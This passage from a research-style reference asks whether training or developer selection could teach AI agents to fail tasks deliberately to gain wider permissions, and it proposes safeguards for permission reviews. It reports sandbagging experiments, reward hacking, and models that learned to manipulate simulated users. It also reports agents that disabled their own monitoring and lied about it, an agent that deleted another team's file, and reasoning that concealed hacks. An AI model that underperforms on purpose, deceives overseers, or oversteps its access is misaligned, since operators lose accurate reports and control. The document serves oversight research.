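| Developers select versions by later performance | Those from every task in the comparison | Possible, even if the agent's own training gives none |

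If software restores the agent's files and permissions after each task and scores each task separately, no later tasks count, so the agent loses 1 by failing and gains nothing. It might still fail because of a habit it learned elsewhere, but this training would discourage the habit.

A partial reset between attempts may not remove the incentive to fail. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment restarts after each attempt, but the model keeps a transcript of all earlier attempts. This kind of training can credit an early attempt with the rewards of later ones. The agent still gains no access by failing if the restart also restores its permissions, but if only the files are restored, training could reward an early failure because later attempts would keep the wider access.

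#### A simulated approver

Suppose an episode contains 50 small jobs and a simulated approver responds to failures, with the same chance, gain and loss as in the example. An agent that fails the first job has 49 left, so its expected gain is 49 × 0.025 = 1.225, compared with a loss of 1. If it fails the tenth job instead, only 40 are left, and the expected gain of 1 no longer exceeds the loss.

A failed step can reduce an agent's reward much less than a failed job. If an agent can make one command fail, receive wider access and still finish the job, it may lose only a little time. If this lowers its reward by 0.01, a single later job is enough to make the failure worthwhile.

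For training to reward failing, the approver's decision must also depend on the failure. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software answers the agent's requests for confirmation with a random yes or no, so the agent cannot make a yes more likely by failing first. More realistic approvers could create an incentive to fail. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users whose trust depends on how an agent behaved on earlier days. The researchers used these simulated users only for evaluation, but an agent trained with them could learn to influence their later decisions.

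*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) showed that training can reinforce a step whose reward comes only later. A model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. The researchers also trained models on each step separately, rewarding the step without regard to what happened afterwards. These models scored lower on their own tests but higher on independent ones.

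For permissions, this method would remove the incentive to fail at one step in order to gain access at the next. But the incentive could return if an overseer approved of a failure because the rest of the run went well. In another experiment, on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues scored each step by letting a fixed model continue from it and checking the result. The trained model again learned to pass on information about applicants' nationality that it was supposed to leave out.

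#### Learning that continues across tasks

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. If users give such an agent lasting permissions after a failure, later versions can benefit from the added access.

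Granting wider access after a failure creates a direct incentive to fail only if training connects the later benefit to the failure. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If that feedback alone determines the edit's reward, a failed edit gets no credit for a task that goes better the following week.

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to the information a harness stores between tasks as learning. An agent could save a note that reporting a failure had led to write access, and read the note the next time it sought more access. This would not require a training method that adds up rewards, but the agent would have to work out that failing again might help.

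#### Selection by developers

Developers also shape agents by comparing versions and keeping the best. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), for example, a coding agent wrote new harnesses for a fixed model, using the code, scores and records of earlier attempts. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses. The harnesses' stored state reset between tasks, so no harness could benefit from access it had gained in an earlier task.

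A company might instead compare versions over a month of real work and leave their permissions in place between tasks. This would favour any version that had gained useful access through early failures. Over 100 tasks, a version that fails an easy first task would average 99 × 0.025 − 1, or about 1.5, extra successes.

Such a small benefit would be hard to detect. If two equally good versions each succeed at about 70 percent of tasks, they will often differ by six or seven successes in 100 by chance alone. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reduces this noise by running every candidate five times, but the candidates' averages would still often differ by about three successes in 100. Selection would miss many benefits of this size, though it could find larger ones.

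When selection does find such a version, its score may not show how it succeeded. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), three optimised prompts for the same model all scored 100 percent. One made the model ask for the information it needed, while the other two made it rely almost entirely on a visible ranking that happened to indicate the right choice. When the researchers reversed the relationship between the ranking and the right choice, the prompt that made the model ask still scored 100 percent and the other two scored 0.

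### How selection can expose a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that selection can even favour behaviour that an agent's own training discourages. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's behaviour changes its future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, rather than by predicting clicks better. An agent whose failures bring it wider access also changes the conditions it will work under.

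Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. They tested for this with a repeated game in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating therefore resembles deliberately failing a task to get wider access, because the learner gives up 0.5 now for a certain gain of 1 later. The researchers used a learning method that counted only the current reward, and the learners almost always defected, as intended.

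The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The rewards stayed the same, but in large populations many learners now cooperated. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so cooperators tend to survive selection even though their own training pushes them to defect.

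Cooperation also emerged when selection happened after every round, which left no time for a later reward to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest this was because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is still benefiting from that. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, made a similar mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

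Lasting permissions could cause the same confusion. If the agents that fail most often also have the widest access, that access may make their current results look better. Developers could then favour these agents even without counting any later rewards.

To remedy this, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited a different learner. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level in most cases, but still reached 20 percent in some small populations. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster. For agents, the equivalent would be to pass permissions to a different version after each task, so that no version kept the access it gained by failing.

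These learners were very simple, and the researchers had built the incentive into their environments. The experiments show that selection can expose a hidden incentive, but they do not show how strong the effect would be in a language-model agent.

### Why learning algorithms respond differently to intervention

Learning algorithms also differ in whether they account for a supervisor's interventions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines cases where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for instance because a supervisor overrode it.

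In one experiment, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can either complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

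| Algorithm | Where it works | What it does in simulation | What it does in reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

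The differences come from how each algorithm treats the agent's next action. Q-learning values a plan as if the agent will be free to take the best available action, and Virtual Sarsa as if the agent will take the action its policy chooses. Neither accounts for the supervisor, so agents trained with either algorithm keep choosing a plan that the supervisor always stops.

Empirical Sarsa learns from what actually happened next. It learns to avoid choosing reality because that leads to an abort, but it doesn't learn to change the behaviour that causes the abort. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total reward, so they can favour anything that raises the total. Here they found a policy that misleads the supervisor by behaving well in simulation. This policy gives up a reward in one situation to gain more freedom in another, much like an agent that fails a task in order to get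 wider access. Developers who select versions only by their results are using a similar method.

An algorithm that ignores interventions might still take the benefits of failing into account. The results for Q-learning concern a supervisor who changes the agent's action. An agent that fails on purpose carries out the action it chose, and the wider access it is then given changes the situation it faces next. Q-learning takes such changes into account if it gives weight to later rewards.

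The way a harness records refusals can also affect what an agent learns. The transcript normally shows the command the agent tried and the error it received. Training on that transcript can teach the agent that refusals are part of how the environment works and that wider access prevents them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained their models with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to better results. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that under such methods, a step provides no learning signal if a supervisor replaces the agent's action. Earlier steps still provide one, so an agent could learn to use them to avoid or provoke an intervention.

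### Objections from cost and replacement

Failing usually lowers an agent's reward, because most training rewards agents mainly for completing tasks. The agent would also have to fail often enough during training for the later benefit to appear. These are good reasons to doubt that an agent would learn to fail tasks it can easily complete.

But the penalty for failure must work as intended. Cursor originally left examples out of training when Composer produced an invalid tool call. On tasks where it would probably fail, Composer learned to produce invalid calls and so avoid a negative reward. Training therefore favored failing this way over trying, even though failure brought no later access. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

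Operators may also replace an agent that fails. Suppose each later task is worth 0.7 to the agent, and a failure carries a 5 percent chance of replacement, after which the agent receives no reward. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 per later task, which is more than the 0.025 it would gain from wider access. Failing therefore never increases the agent's total expected reward, however many tasks follow. The same holds for any chance of replacement above about 3.6 percent.

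A person could instead keep the agent but restrict it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data an AI assistant could share. When the assistant requested only necessary data, 17.2 percent of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6 percent when it also requested unnecessary data.

Participants answered fewer questions of the second kind, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share", which may explain part of the difference. But the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68 to about 79 percent even with fewer questions, so many people seem to have become more cautious. The study is only indirect evidence about failed tasks, because the assistant's mistake was asking for too much.

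People may also restrict an agent that oversteps its limits. In a study of 30 people, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant overstepped its user's limits after respecting them. Trust rose by an average of only 1.27 points when an assistant went back to respecting them.

Success can also bring wider access. According to The Decoder, the share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval rises to more than 40 percent after about 750 sessions. The condition should therefore use the difference between the chance of wider access after a failure and the chance after a success. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.3, failing raises the chance by only 0.2, and more than 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05) = 100 later tasks must count for training to reward the failure.

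Asking for wider access is often a better strategy still. Suppose a request lowers the agent's reward by 0.01 through lost time and has a 0.4 chance of bringing wider access. Failing raises that chance by only 0.1 and lowers the reward by a further 0.99. If wider access adds 0.05 to the reward for each later task, failing beats asking only if more than 0.99 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05) = 198 later tasks count toward the agent's total reward.

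This objection is weaker if the agent has no way to ask for wider access, if training penalises such requests, or if the approver refuses requests but grants access after failures. App developers who make an app stop working when a user refuses a permission are relying on the user to give in.

### Failing without a plan

In planned failure, an agent could complete a task but deliberately fails because it expects to be given wider access. Training can reinforce two similar behaviours, giving up early and overstating how much access it needs, even if the agent plans nothing.

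Early surrender means stopping at an obstacle the agent could have overcome. Suppose a success earns 1, a failed attempt earns −1 and stopping with a report earns 0. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of success, trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes stopping more likely. Cursor's Composer similarly learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It edited less and less often until Cursor changed the reward.

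Early surrender can still cause permission creep if a person responds by widening the agent's access, even if training never rewarded the grant.

Exaggerated need means requesting more access than a task requires. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, requesting write access to every repository in four attempts and to just one repository in the other four. If the attempts with broad requests average a reward of 0.8, because the agent meets fewer refusals afterwards, and those with narrow requests average 0.6, training will make broad requests more common. Tu and Tu used a method that compares groups of attempts in this way, but their penalty for excess authority works against this outcome.

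A habit of failing in ways that lead to wider access could also develop without a plan, if selection repeatedly favoured versions of an agent that happened to have it. Evidence that agents respond to incentives is therefore not enough to show that they plan. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for rule-breaking that helps an agent reach its goal, found that agents broke rules more often when doing so was more useful, but found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

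Researchers could separate planned failure from the other two behaviours by credibly telling a trained agent that its permissions will reset after the task. An agent that was failing on purpose to gain access for later tasks would have no reason to continue, while one that had learned to stop early or ask for too much would probably behave as before. An unplanned habit of failing for access might also persist, so unchanged behaviour would not rule out that training had rewarded failure.

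## Evidence on deliberate failure in trained models

No published experiment seems to have trained agents in a setting where failing a task leads to wider permissions. The available evidence covers parts of the argument separately, such as whether a model can underperform on purpose and whether training on people's reactions teaches it to influence them. Each part could be true without an agent ever failing tasks on purpose to gain permissions.

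### Giving up on solvable tasks

The closest experiment rewarded an agent for a safe kind of failure. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, going to an easily reached safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Every maze was solvable, but with each of two standard reinforcement learning methods, the agent soon went to the safe square every time.

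This agent earned 0.4 per maze when it could have learned to earn much more. Training favors whichever choice earns more at the agent's current success rate, regardless of what the agent might achieve later. If an agent solves 20 percent of mazes, trying earns 0.2 on average, while the safe square earns 0.4. Once the agent almost always chooses the safe square, it rarely solves a maze, so training has few successes to reinforce. When the reward for the safe square was 0.1, the agent stopped using it. At 0.2 the agent solved some mazes but quickly stopped improving, and at every tested value from 0.3 upwards it gave up on the mazes.

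An agent could therefore learn to fail tasks that it would have mastered with more practice. This is most likely early in training, when the agent has the least to lose by failing. But Arora and colleagues rewarded the maze agent immediately for the safe square, whereas wider access would bring reward only through later tasks, which makes the connection between failure and reward harder to learn. The maze agent also learned to give up early, but it showed no sign of planning.

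Language models that the researchers trained to abstain from mathematics problems could also collapse into always abstaining under a standard method. A modified method avoided this by maintaining the pressure to succeed. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

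### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on AI scheming research, describes two early experiments. In one, the researchers instructed a model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

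The second experiment is more relevant to permissions because the model had to connect failing with its goal. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the consequence of failing. An agent that deliberately fails in order to get wider access would have to learn from experience that failure leads to wider access, and would need some reason to value that access.

A newer test in *Propensities Please* (2026) makes the consequence depend on a single answer. The model is told that it has answered ten questions correctly and that any model with more than ten correct answers will have its capacity for sabotage removed, so it can keep that capacity by answering the next question wrong. The prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. The test also covers only failure that preserves an existing ability, not failure that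 gains the model new permissions.

Deliberate underperformance can also survive training meant to remove it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow specific strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore their performance. The models kept underperforming on the targeted tasks and still did well on unrelated ones. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries, so it can't improve performance on a problem if every attempt earns the same low reward.

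Jang and colleagues built deliberate underperformance into the models, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. They found that monitors could detect the underperformance whether they read the models' reasoning or saw only their actions, and that training on good solutions quickly restored the hidden abilities.

Jang and colleagues also tested current frontier models without training them to underperform. Some reasoned explicitly about underperforming when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when it was in the system prompt. The researchers conclude that the models can already reason about such a strategy, and that the main obstacle is acting on it.

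*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap on programming tasks. Models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, then produced correct code. The paper suggests that code is harder to get wrong on purpose because it has to run. This is only partly reassuring for coding agents, which can fail without writing bad code. An agent can stop at the first denied request and report that it lacks access, which looks the same as an honest failure.

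### Influencing the person who responds

An agent that fails on purpose gains wider access only if someone responds by granting it, so it matters whether training can teach a model to influence people's responses. The best-known evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback.

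Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In a company with 50 engineers, 2 percent is one person. An agent that failed only for the one engineer who always grants broad access would seem reliable to the other 49, and its overall failure rate would barely change.

However, Williams and Carroll used feedback from simulated users as the reward, and chose settings in which a model could exploit it. A grant of access is not itself a training reward. When Cursor trained Composer on the reactions of real users, the unwanted habits it reported were evasive.

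How an agent describes its failures also affects what access people grant it. An engineer who reads that an agent "lacks permission" will probably check the permissions first, even if the real cause is a mistake in the code. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examined whether models still tell users about their failures after training that rewards only the result. It found that such reporting was unstable under reinforcement learning. A developer who retrains an agent therefore can't assume that it will report failures as honestly as before.

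### Unintended ways of earning reward

There is much more evidence of reward hacking than of deliberate failure. In reward hacking, training teaches agents to earn rewards in ways their developers didn't intend. *LEGO-RL* (2026) measured several such shortcuts in the training of coding agents before its developers blocked them. Depending on the setting, agents read the project's saved history, which can contain the solution, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 percent. They edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent and downloaded the published fix at a rate of 1.9 percent.

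The developers blocked the downloads with a firewall and hid the project's history while the agent worked. In such an environment, wider access could help an agent far more than the small improvements in earlier examples, because network access might let it find the answer directly. Suppose network access raised the success rate from 70 to 95 percent. If failing a task always led to network access, an agent that deliberately failed one task it was certain to pass would need only five later tasks to come out ahead.

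Results from Google's training of its Gemini models suggest that a model's written reasoning may not reveal deliberate failure. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

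If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. An agent's reasoning is one of the few places where a plan to fail might be visible, so developers who penalise reasoning that reveals one could lose the evidence without stopping the behaviour.

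That run was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports only rare attempts to game the grading during Gemini 4 Argon's own training.

Rates of cheating vary widely between released models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Training capable agents therefore doesn't inevitably make them cheat often. But the benchmark measures cheating to complete tasks, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would resist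 an incentive to fail.

Agents can also pick up a shortcut without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the shared record of earlier submissions was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated, about the same share as with an empty record. If the record showed that an agent had gained wider access after failing a task, other agents might copy the failure, although Vaid tested only cheats that made work appear successful.

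### Overeager agents and strategic ones

Most of this cheating is stronger evidence that agents try too hard to finish tasks than that they are willing to fail them. Faisal describes an example from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent overstepped its limits to complete the task, whereas an agent failing deliberately to gain wider access would leave the task unfinished.

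OpenAI's account of two incidents in October fits the same reading. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The false denial is harder to explain by persistence alone, though the agent could have misreported its work without any aim beyond the task.

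Unclear instructions explain some cases of apparent cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test of "your ability" in which OpenAI's model Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five attempts, and lost. Given a clear rule, the model accepted failure rather than break it. Five attempts is a small sample, but an agent determined to win at any cost should have used the engine at least once.

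The same distinction applies to the agents that switched to administrator tools after a temporary error, and to the Claude agent that searched for other access tokens after a failed login. They were responding to a failure, and nothing suggests they had caused it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a large security incident involving OpenAI's agents. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for other agents. They accepted a possible loss on one task for a later benefit, as an agent that fails deliberately to gain access would have to do. But these agents only risked failure and did not aim for it, and the benefit was information about the automated scorer, not access granted by a person.

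Ordinary failures are also so common that a few deliberate ones would be hard to find. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) classified 526 failures by agents on very long software tasks. Faulty code and running out of time accounted for 73 percent, and reward hacking for another 15.4 percent. An AI model assigned the causes from the agents' records and would probably have classed a deliberate programming mistake as faulty code.

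### A direct test

An experiment could test the whole chain at once. The design below is this reference's own.

Researchers would train two groups of agents from the same model on episodes of 11 coding jobs. A reference solution confirms that the first job in each episode needs only the baseline permissions. Wider access raises the agent's success rate on the other ten from 60 to 80 percent. Each completed job earns 1 point, and training counts all the points in the episode equally.

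In the first group, a simulated approver widens the agent's scope if the agent fails the first job. In the control group, the approver widens it in the same share of episodes but chooses those episodes at random. Both groups thus get equally used to wider access, but only the first can get it by failing. The table shows the average points per episode, assuming that half of the control group's episodes bring wider access.

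| Group | Completes the first job | Fails the first job |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access after failure | 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7 | 0 + 10 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Wider access at random | 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 8 | 0 + 10 × 0.7 = 7 |

Only the first job should affect the agent's access. If failures on later jobs also widened it, an agent that fails 40 percent of those jobs despite trying would soon get wider access anyway, so it would gain much less by failing the first job on purpose. Likewise, an agent at work that often fails despite trying has little reason to also fail on purpose.

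The agent would also have to fail sometimes during training, and benefit from it, for training to reinforce failure. If the agent initially completes 90 percent of first jobs and attempts each episode eight times, about 57 percent of these sets of eight will contain at least one failure to compare with the successes.

The test environment could spoil the results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 16 training environments in which constant answers such as "always fail" earned much of the score. It recommends checking that agents that always fail or do nothing score about zero. Here, the check should apply only to the first job, because failing it is supposed to raise the later scores. The software should also report a broken test environment separately, so that it doesn't count as a failure and trigger a grant of wider access. Agents shouldn't see one another's records, because a habit could then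 spread between them without training.

After training, the researchers would compare failure rates on new first jobs for which the baseline permissions are enough. About 700 jobs per group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10 to 15 percent. But separate training runs can produce quite different agents, as Tu and Tu's three runs did, so each group would need agents from several runs.

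If the first group failed more often, training its agents on a few good solutions could confirm that they could do the jobs, since such training quickly restored hidden abilities in Jang's models. Telling the agents that their permissions would reset after the first job would then help show whether they were failing in order to get more access later or out of habit.

The researchers should also vary the benefit. If wider access raised later success only from 60 to 65 percent, failing the first job would lead to a total of 6.5 points, compared with 7 for succeeding, so failure would no longer raise the total score. A higher failure rate even then would suggest that training had gone wrong in some other way, perhaps as it did in the mazes.

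A positive result with the larger benefit would show that training can teach an agent to fail for access, but not that the much weaker incentives in ordinary training do so. A negative result would be more informative about the risk in ordinary training. If agents didn't learn to fail when failing raised their total from 7 to 8 points, they would be unlikely to learn it from an occasional grant of access that helps a little on a later task.

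## Reviewing a request for wider access

A company that receives a request for access can check whether a missing permission caused the failure and how little access would fix it, though it usually can't tell whether training rewarded its agent for failing.

### One failed deployment

Suppose the invented company also has an agent that deploys its website, which means copying each new version to the server that the public uses. The agent can write to the website's storage bucket and restart the web server. One afternoon the deployment stops with an access-denied error, and the agent asks for an administrator role in the company's cloud account. A careful reviewer would take four steps:

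1. Reproduce the failure. The reviewer runs the same deployment script in a test copy of the system, with exactly the agent's permissions. If it now succeeds, the error was probably temporary and no grant is needed. Here the script fails again, and the cloud provider's log shows a refused attempt to write to a second bucket, which holds backups.
2. Decide whether permissions caused it. The reviewer reruns the script in the test copy with full access, much as Multiview does when it looks for the cause of a denial. If the script still failed, something else would be wrong and a grant alone wouldn't help. Here it succeeds.
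3. Test the smallest sufficient grant. The reviewer takes away full access and adds only permission to write to the backup bucket. The script succeeds, so the agent doesn't need the administrator role. The reviewer also tries a few requests that should still fail, such as reading customer records.
4. Record the reason. The record names the task, the refused operation, the test results, the person who approved the grant and the date it ends. It also includes the rejected request for an administrator role, because a list of grants alone would not show that an agent keeps asking for too much.

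However, the website doesn't need the second bucket. The agent had added a backup step to the script that morning. Access was in fact refused and the grant was narrow, but none of the tests would have shown that the failure was avoidable.

| What happened | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The agent reported a refusal that never occurred | The provider's log |
| A temporary outage caused the error | Running the script again |
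| A bug would break the deployment anyway | Running the script with full access |
| The agent asked for more than the script needs | Testing a smaller grant |
| The agent added a step that needs extra access | Comparing the script with the last one that worked |
| The agent gave up although its permissions were enough | A second attempt by someone else with the same permissions |

The last two checks go beyond the basic procedure and take more work, but they matter. Davidovich and colleagues found that restrictions that block the usual solution often leave another one open. A company could save these checks for grants that are broad or have no early end date.

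No step shows whether the agent failed on purpose, though the reviewer often doesn't need to know. If an agent deliberately puts a bug in the script, the deployment fails even with full access, so the reviewer has no reason to grant more. But if it deliberately chooses a method that needs more access, the first three steps all support its request.

### Separating the requester from the approver

The engineer whose build failed requested wider access for the agent and approved it herself, and she needed it to meet a deadline. A colleague without a deadline would find it easier to ask why the agent needed write access to 50 repositories. If the colleague sometimes refuses, failing also becomes a less reliable way for the agent to gain access.

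The evidence that this separation helps is indirect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about approving requests without much thought when rushing, but no published study seems to have compared approvers with and without a deadline. A colleague who receives dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them. Separation causes delays, so the company might let the engineer approve access for one urgent task and have the colleague review it the next day.

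In joint guidance on agents released on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend that when an agent passes authority to another agent, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Under the guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

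The agencies also advise organisations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to "roll back autonomy and access in response to failures". Reducing access after failures, rather than widening it, would remove an agent's incentive to fail in order to gain access, but could give it a reason to hide its failures. The company would therefore need to detect failures without relying on the agent's own reports.

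In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval. The agency advised people to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review and approve their actions. A reviewer could have protected the other customer only if the approval request had mentioned the waiting list.

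### Showing approvers the exact effect

An agent's description of an action can leave out the part that matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested how much this affects approval by giving 15 language models 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones to approve or refuse. The models saw either the agent's description or a summary that separate software had generated from the action.

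| What the approver saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The exact action | 98% | 16% |

The test materials caused most of the mistaken refusals. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages, and models often cited the placeholder as their reason for refusing. Without those cases, the rate of mistaken refusals would have been about 2 percent.

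No people took part, so the study can't show how much the exact summary would help a tired engineer. The researchers also simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. For that approver, the exact summary made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation. The 15 language models performed about equally well with and without it.

An accurate summary is useful only if the approved action is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight agent frameworks and found that in four, the action could change after approval. European payment rules address a similar problem by tying a customer's approval code to the amount and the recipient.

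The experiment covered actions such as sending messages, not grants of access. An approver who sees only the exact action for a grant, such as "assign the administrator role", may not learn what the agent could then do. A better summary would list what the agent would newly be able to access, as Multiview does by replaying requests. For the failed build, the summary could have shown the engineer that the agent would gain write access to 50 repositories, that its task used one of them, and that the grant had no end date.

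### Choosing permissions from the task description

Software could avoid some of these requests by using the task description to choose an agent's permissions before the agent starts work. The agent then can't influence that first choice by failing.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, published in September 2026, tested this approach. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a model predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't form a forbidden combination with another permission. For example, most departments may not combine reading a database with sending web requests.

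The data come from an earlier paper, Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. They consist of 600 synthetic task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments, each labeled with which of 15 permissions the task needs. A human review of 60 labels found almost complete agreement, but Noyan calculated it after the reviewers had settled disputed cases.

The evaluation used 500 tasks for training and 100 for testing. It compared a small language model trained on this data, Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples in its prompt, and a simple model based on word frequencies. Some tasks received an unneeded permission and lacked a necessary one, so they count in both columns.

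| Model | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lack a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, should be at least 0.90. No version met both. The test was also small, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the small model's 21 percent is wide, from about 14 to 30 percent.

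If an agent does 200 tasks a day, a 21 percent error rate leaves 42 of them without a permission they need. According to the evaluation, these tasks will either fail or prompt the user for extra grants. Scopes that are too narrow can therefore cause the failures that lead people to widen access. If people respond with broad permanent grants, the agent could end up with more access than a slightly wider initial scope would have given it.

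In the evaluation, the full system also removed 84.4 percent of permissions, weighted by risk, while limits based on roles alone removed 27.9 percent. But both figures are relative to an agent that holds all 15 permissions, and they include needed permissions that were wrongly withheld, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent.

Rules against combinations of permissions can cause failures too. When the evaluation applied them to whole departmental roles, without the model's predictions, they blocked 28 of the data department's 90 legitimate tasks. The role included permission to read uploaded files, so the rule removed web access even though none of those tasks needed to read one. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use both permissions would have avoided almost all of these failures, but the evaluation didn't test such a rule.

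Even a perfect model could choose only from the permissions that exist. A quarter of the small model's unneeded grants were for permission to read a database, which covered both harmless and sensitive records. Splitting that permission into narrower ones would probably help more than using a better model. Real tasks may also be harder to predict than these synthetic ones, because people describe them vaguely.

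### Rules that users write beforehand

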